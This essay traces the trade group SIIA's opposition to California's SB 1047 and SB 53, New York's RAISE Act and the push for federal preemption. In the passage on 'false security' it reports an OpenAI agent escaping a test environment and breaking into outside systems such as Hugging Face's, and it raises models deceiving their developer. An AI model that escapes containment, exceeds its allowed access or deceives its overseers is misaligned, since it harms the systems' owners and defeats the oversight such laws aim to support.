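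Other opponents made many of the same arguments. OpenAI (2024) came closest to SIIA's position: it wanted federal rules for frontier models, supported the AI Safety Institute, warned that engineers would leave California, and would have left subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. The National Venture Capital Association told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the bill could stifle innovation (NVCA, 2024) and later signed the Chamber's letter. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives urged a veto on 15 August. They emphasized the effect on open-source software and, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what end users did. SIIA cited their letter in its own. Another coalition, including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, acknowledged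 that the amendments had been made in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024).

### The veto

Newsom hinted at his doubts on 17 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. The law firm Covington & Burling quotes him as worrying about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024).

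Newsom vetoed the bill twelve days later. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting.

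SIIA endorsed the argument about size by signing the March letter, but did not repeat it in its August texts. The Chamber repeated it in September. Newsom's preference for looking at how people use AI is closer to Lekas's essay, and he shared SIIA's respect for the AI Safety Institute. But he did not adopt SIIA's central claim. His veto message does not discuss a developer's liability for misuse by others or mention open models.

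Newsom contradicted SIIA on the role of the states. He rejected the view that California had no part in regulating the national security risks of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and announced that experts would help it develop safeguards. His complaint about smaller models could justify a law that covered more developers than SB 1047 did.

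SIIA nonetheless called the veto "the right decision" and thanked Newsom for considering "the concerns we laid out in our veto letter". In the same statement, it praised him for signing laws on AI in political advertising and on sexual deepfakes. That praise fits Lekas's argument in the *Los Angeles Times* that states should target particular abuses.

SIIA's thanks don't show that its letter changed Newsom's mind. He named no trade group in his veto message and made no argument that he could have found only in SIIA's letter. Several other organizations had also asked for a veto, for overlapping reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports Newsom saying that the decision on a bill like this one depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. Nothing found so far shows whether SIIA had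 such a call.

Contemporary accounts attribute the bill's defeat to others. The *Los Angeles Times* article does not mention SIIA. It reports that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters in the first half of 2024, and describes Newsom's long friendships with technology executives. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) points to OpenAI, Meta, prominent researchers and members of Congress. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, thanks the investor Martin Casado for organizing opponents, and Clément Delangue and Yann LeCun for defending open models.

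## SIIA's position on SB 53 and later frontier AI laws

SIIA also opposed SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener wrote after the SB 1047 veto, and asked Newsom to veto it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Less than three weeks later, Lekas called the new law a "vast improvement" on SB 1047, but argued that frontier models were a matter for Congress, not the states.

### The working group's report and SB 53

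The experts whom Newsom had promised to consult formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose much more about the risks of their models. It drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid the evidence. It also favored incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations, since developers can disclose only what they know.

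SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added safety disclosures in July, after the report came out, and narrowed them in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the result as a "very light-touch approach". The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Developers that also have annual revenues above $500 million must:

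- publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns

Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about each model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

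| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down copies it controlled | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
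| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 53's maximum fine is a tenth of SB 1047's for a first violation. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework, but not simply because someone used its model to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's fines applied only when a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, but SB 53 has no such condition, so a developer could be fined for a late report that harmed nobody.

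Wiener made more concessions than the working group had asked for. In July he agreed to require annual audits starting in 2030, which committee staff defended in their July analysis by noting that teachers don't let students grade their own exams. He dropped the audits in September to address opponents' concerns. The July amendments would also have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled. Staff acknowledged in July that nobody can fully shut down an open model, as the coalition had argued in March 2024. The September analysis no longer lists the disclosure requirement.

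### SIIA's opposition to SB 53

SIIA does not appear in the September analysis, although several of its allies do. The Consumer Technology Association, which had signed SIIA's 2024 veto request, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which all signed the March 2024 letter, were listed as "oppose unless amended". The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

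SIIA opposed SB 53, though it does not appear on the list. On 8 September, three days after those amendments, it posted on Bluesky that it opposed the bill, whose "vague mandates" risked "repeating SB 1047's flaws". It supported CalCompute in the same post. In its newsletter for August and September, SIIA reported that it had also sent Newsom a veto letter and had taken part in the Chamber's working group on SB 53 throughout the session. Neither the text of the veto letter nor any letter from SIIA to a legislative committee about the bill has been found. If SIIA sent no committee letter, that would explain its absence from the list.

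SIIA was thus harsher in public than the group it was working with. In their joint letter, the Chamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for specific changes, such as 60 days to correct a violation before being fined. BSA, by contrast, was "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047, but its *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, opposed the milder bill outright.

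Lekas gave the fullest account of SIIA's reasons in a statement emailed to the news service Stateline. States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes him calling the bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and saying that it "remains untethered to measurable standards". These complaints conflict, because SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework to the developer, and adding measurable standards would have made it more prescriptive. Lekas may have meant that the bill was strict about paperwork but vague about safety, which is a fair description of a disclosure law. He also warned that the bill would stifle the development of frontier models, but it is hard to see how a disclosure law would do so when several of the largest developers were already publishing similar documents.

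Lekas told Stateline that the same problems had led to the 2024 veto, which is partly right. Newsom had objected to a threshold based on size, and SB 53 kept one. But he had also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, and SB 53 mostly replaced those standards with disclosure requirements.

SIIA's central claim in 2024 was that developers would have to foresee every misuse of their models. That claim does not appear in its Bluesky post or in Lekas's quoted remarks, and SB 53 offered little basis for it. In its letter, the Chamber still asked Wiener to state that a developer's duties did not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". The request had some merit, because a developer might have to report a catastrophe caused by a modified copy of its open model, though reporting a harm is a much lighter duty than preventing it.

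### Lekas's article after the signing

Lekas called the new law "the Impetus Congress Needs" in the title of an article published on 17 October 2025. He praised the law, which SIIA had asked Newsom to veto a few weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a bill can be much better than its predecessor and still be worse than no bill. Lekas also criticized the law on two specific points, its threshold and trade secrets, and argued more generally against state regulation of frontier models.

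The working group's report supports SIIA's complaint about the threshold. The group wrote that computing power works best as an initial filter, and called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build risky models. SB 53 uses both kinds of threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. A threshold that covered DeepSeek would also bring more companies under the law, which seems inconsistent with SIIA's opposition to it.

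SB 53 already gives developers' trade secrets a good deal of protection. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. Incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The remaining danger is that someone steals the confidential summaries from the state, a concern the Chamber also raised.

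Lekas argued more generally that state laws on frontier models give the public a false sense of security and fragment the market, that states lack the necessary expertise, and that the federal government should handle the main risks because they concern national security.

The **false security** argument may be the best of the four. A reader could take a published framework as proof that a model is safe, even though no independent auditor has to check it. The reporting rules also have gaps. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the July 2025 draft also included property damage. OpenAI might still have had to report the escape if the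 models had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but the break-in alone would probably not count. These weaknesses are reasons for a stronger law, however, and SIIA was asking for no state law.

SB 53 requires less of the state than SB 1047 would have, because it creates no board to write safety guidance. The Office of Emergency Services collects and reviews reports. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor vote, estimates that this will cost in the low millions of dollars a year. The Department of Technology's work might cost hundreds of thousands. Those sums would not pay for a laboratory to test frontier models, but the law leaves testing to developers. The state will still need some expertise to judge whether an incident report is complete or a definition is out of date.

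Wiener had tried to limit regulatory fragmentation. SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier models and lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as an alternative way to comply, if they are at least as strict. It can't stop other states from passing different laws. The burden on companies depends on how those laws differ. A company facing deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one, but contradictory duties would be a serious problem.

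Federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign adversaries that no state has, so they are better placed to test a model for national security risks. That does not rule out a state asking a developer what it has tested for. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had already rejected the idea that California had no role here, and signing SB 53 was consistent with that.

Anthropic accepted much of Lekas's premise but supported SB 53. In its letter of support, which the September analysis reproduces, the company agreed that the federal government would ideally handle frontier safety, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs and disclose less. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, which by its own account would formalize what it already did and bind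 its competitors to do the same. Still, Anthropic's argument is a more direct answer to Lekas than a defense of state expertise would be, because Congress had not passed a binding law on catastrophic risk, and without SB 53 there would have been none in 2025.

SIIA did not oppose every state AI law. In October 2025, it praised California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, for "clear, balanced" safeguards. That fits the position Lekas took in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2024.

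### New York's RAISE Act

SIIA opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act during the same months. It sent a letter opposing the bill in May 2025. In June, when the legislature passed the bill, SIIA published a blog post against it and told members that it had been "active behind the scenes". In July, SIIA asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, warning that its "broad and prescriptive requirements" would slow innovation and could drive AI development out of the state.

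SIIA made much the same objections to SB 53, but there was more in the New York bill for it to object to. As passed in June, RAISE barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. SB 53 has no such ban. RAISE also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required incident reports within 72 hours. CCIA (2025) complained that RAISE would make developers "liable for outcomes outside of their control". That overstates a rule about unreasonable risk, for the same reasons as in California, but it would be simply wrong as a description of SB 53.

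These provisions may explain why SIIA praised something in SB 53 once it was law, and why no similar praise for RAISE has been found. SIIA took the same formal position on both bills, asking each governor for a veto.

Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline. California and New York, two of the most important states for AI policy, will therefore have similar laws, which weakens the argument about fragmentation, at least for frontier models.

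### The demand for federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A preemptive law can replace state rules with national ones, or remove state rules without replacing them. Much of the argument since 2025 has been about which Congress would do.

In the spring of 2025, Congress considered a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules on frontier models. SIIA responded in June with a statement supporting "national, uniform rules for AI governance". It is unclear from the summary in SIIA's newsletter whether the association wanted the moratorium itself. The Senate struck the proposal on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

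SIIA kept pressing for a national standard. In late summer it told the Justice Department that differing state laws on privacy, AI and content moderation were costly for interstate commerce, and asked for preemption. It also endorsed Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill to allow testing of AI products under relaxed federal rules.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to review state AI laws and potentially challenge them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). SIIA issued a statement on the order and again looked to Congress for a national law. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January 2026.

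The next proposal was the draft Great American AI Act, which did offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. SIIA commented on it in June 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its "sweeping preemption" of state AI laws made it harmful on balance as written. A narrower draft could address this objection by replacing SB 53 and RAISE while leaving other state AI laws in place.

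Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. According to Obernolte's office, it would also set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. TechNet responded by calling for a federal framework for evaluating national security risks.

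No SIIA statement on the FRONTIER Act has been found. SIIA has usually objected both to states regulating frontier models and to prescriptive duties, and its position on this bill would help show which objection matters more to it. The bill is federal but includes audits, which SB 53 lacks. SIIA should therefore welcome it if it mainly objects to state regulation, but should like it less than SB 53, which it opposed, if it mainly objects to prescriptive duties.

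LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. No evidence was found that Congress has since passed it or any other law preempting state rules on frontier models. In November, New York was registering developers under RAISE. As of early December 2026, SB 53 remains in force.

### What became of the federal work

In August 2024, SIIA advised California to leave oversight to the federal government, particularly the AI Safety Institute. The coalition letters it signed that spring also relied on President Biden's executive order.

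President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than four months after the veto of SB 1047. The revocation ended the federal reporting duty that the bill was said to conflict with and confirmed Wiener's doubts about federal action.

In March 2025, SIIA organized a coalition letter about the importance of NIST's work on AI. In June, the Commerce Department reorganized the AI Safety Institute under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and kept it within NIST. SIIA supported the change and in July welcomed the White House's plan for CAISI to lead on national security evaluations. SIIA thus consistently backed the body it had told California to wait for. CAISI evaluates models and helps develop standards, but it cannot order developers to publish safety frameworks or fine them for violating those frameworks.

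Lekas argued in 2024 that overseeing frontier models took "massive resources" that no state had. Eighteen months later, in *Future of AI Innovation* (February 2026), SIIA supported a Senate bill to strengthen NIST and CAISI. It acknowledged that NIST was under-resourced and asked Congress to provide more federal resources.

Lekas's better argument against SB 1047 was that nobody had agreed on how to measure or reduce the risks of frontier models. Standards for doing so were also late. At the end of July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, the White House had shared a draft framework of standards with the leading developers but had not published it. It was also reportedly considering an independent regulator to vet models for safety.

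SIIA's advice to "hit pause" turned out better in Sacramento than in Washington. In the year after the veto, California produced an expert report and a new law, SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, after giving SB 1047 only measured support, and even Lekas preferred it to SB 1047. But California passed SB 53 against SIIA's advice, instead of waiting for federal standards.
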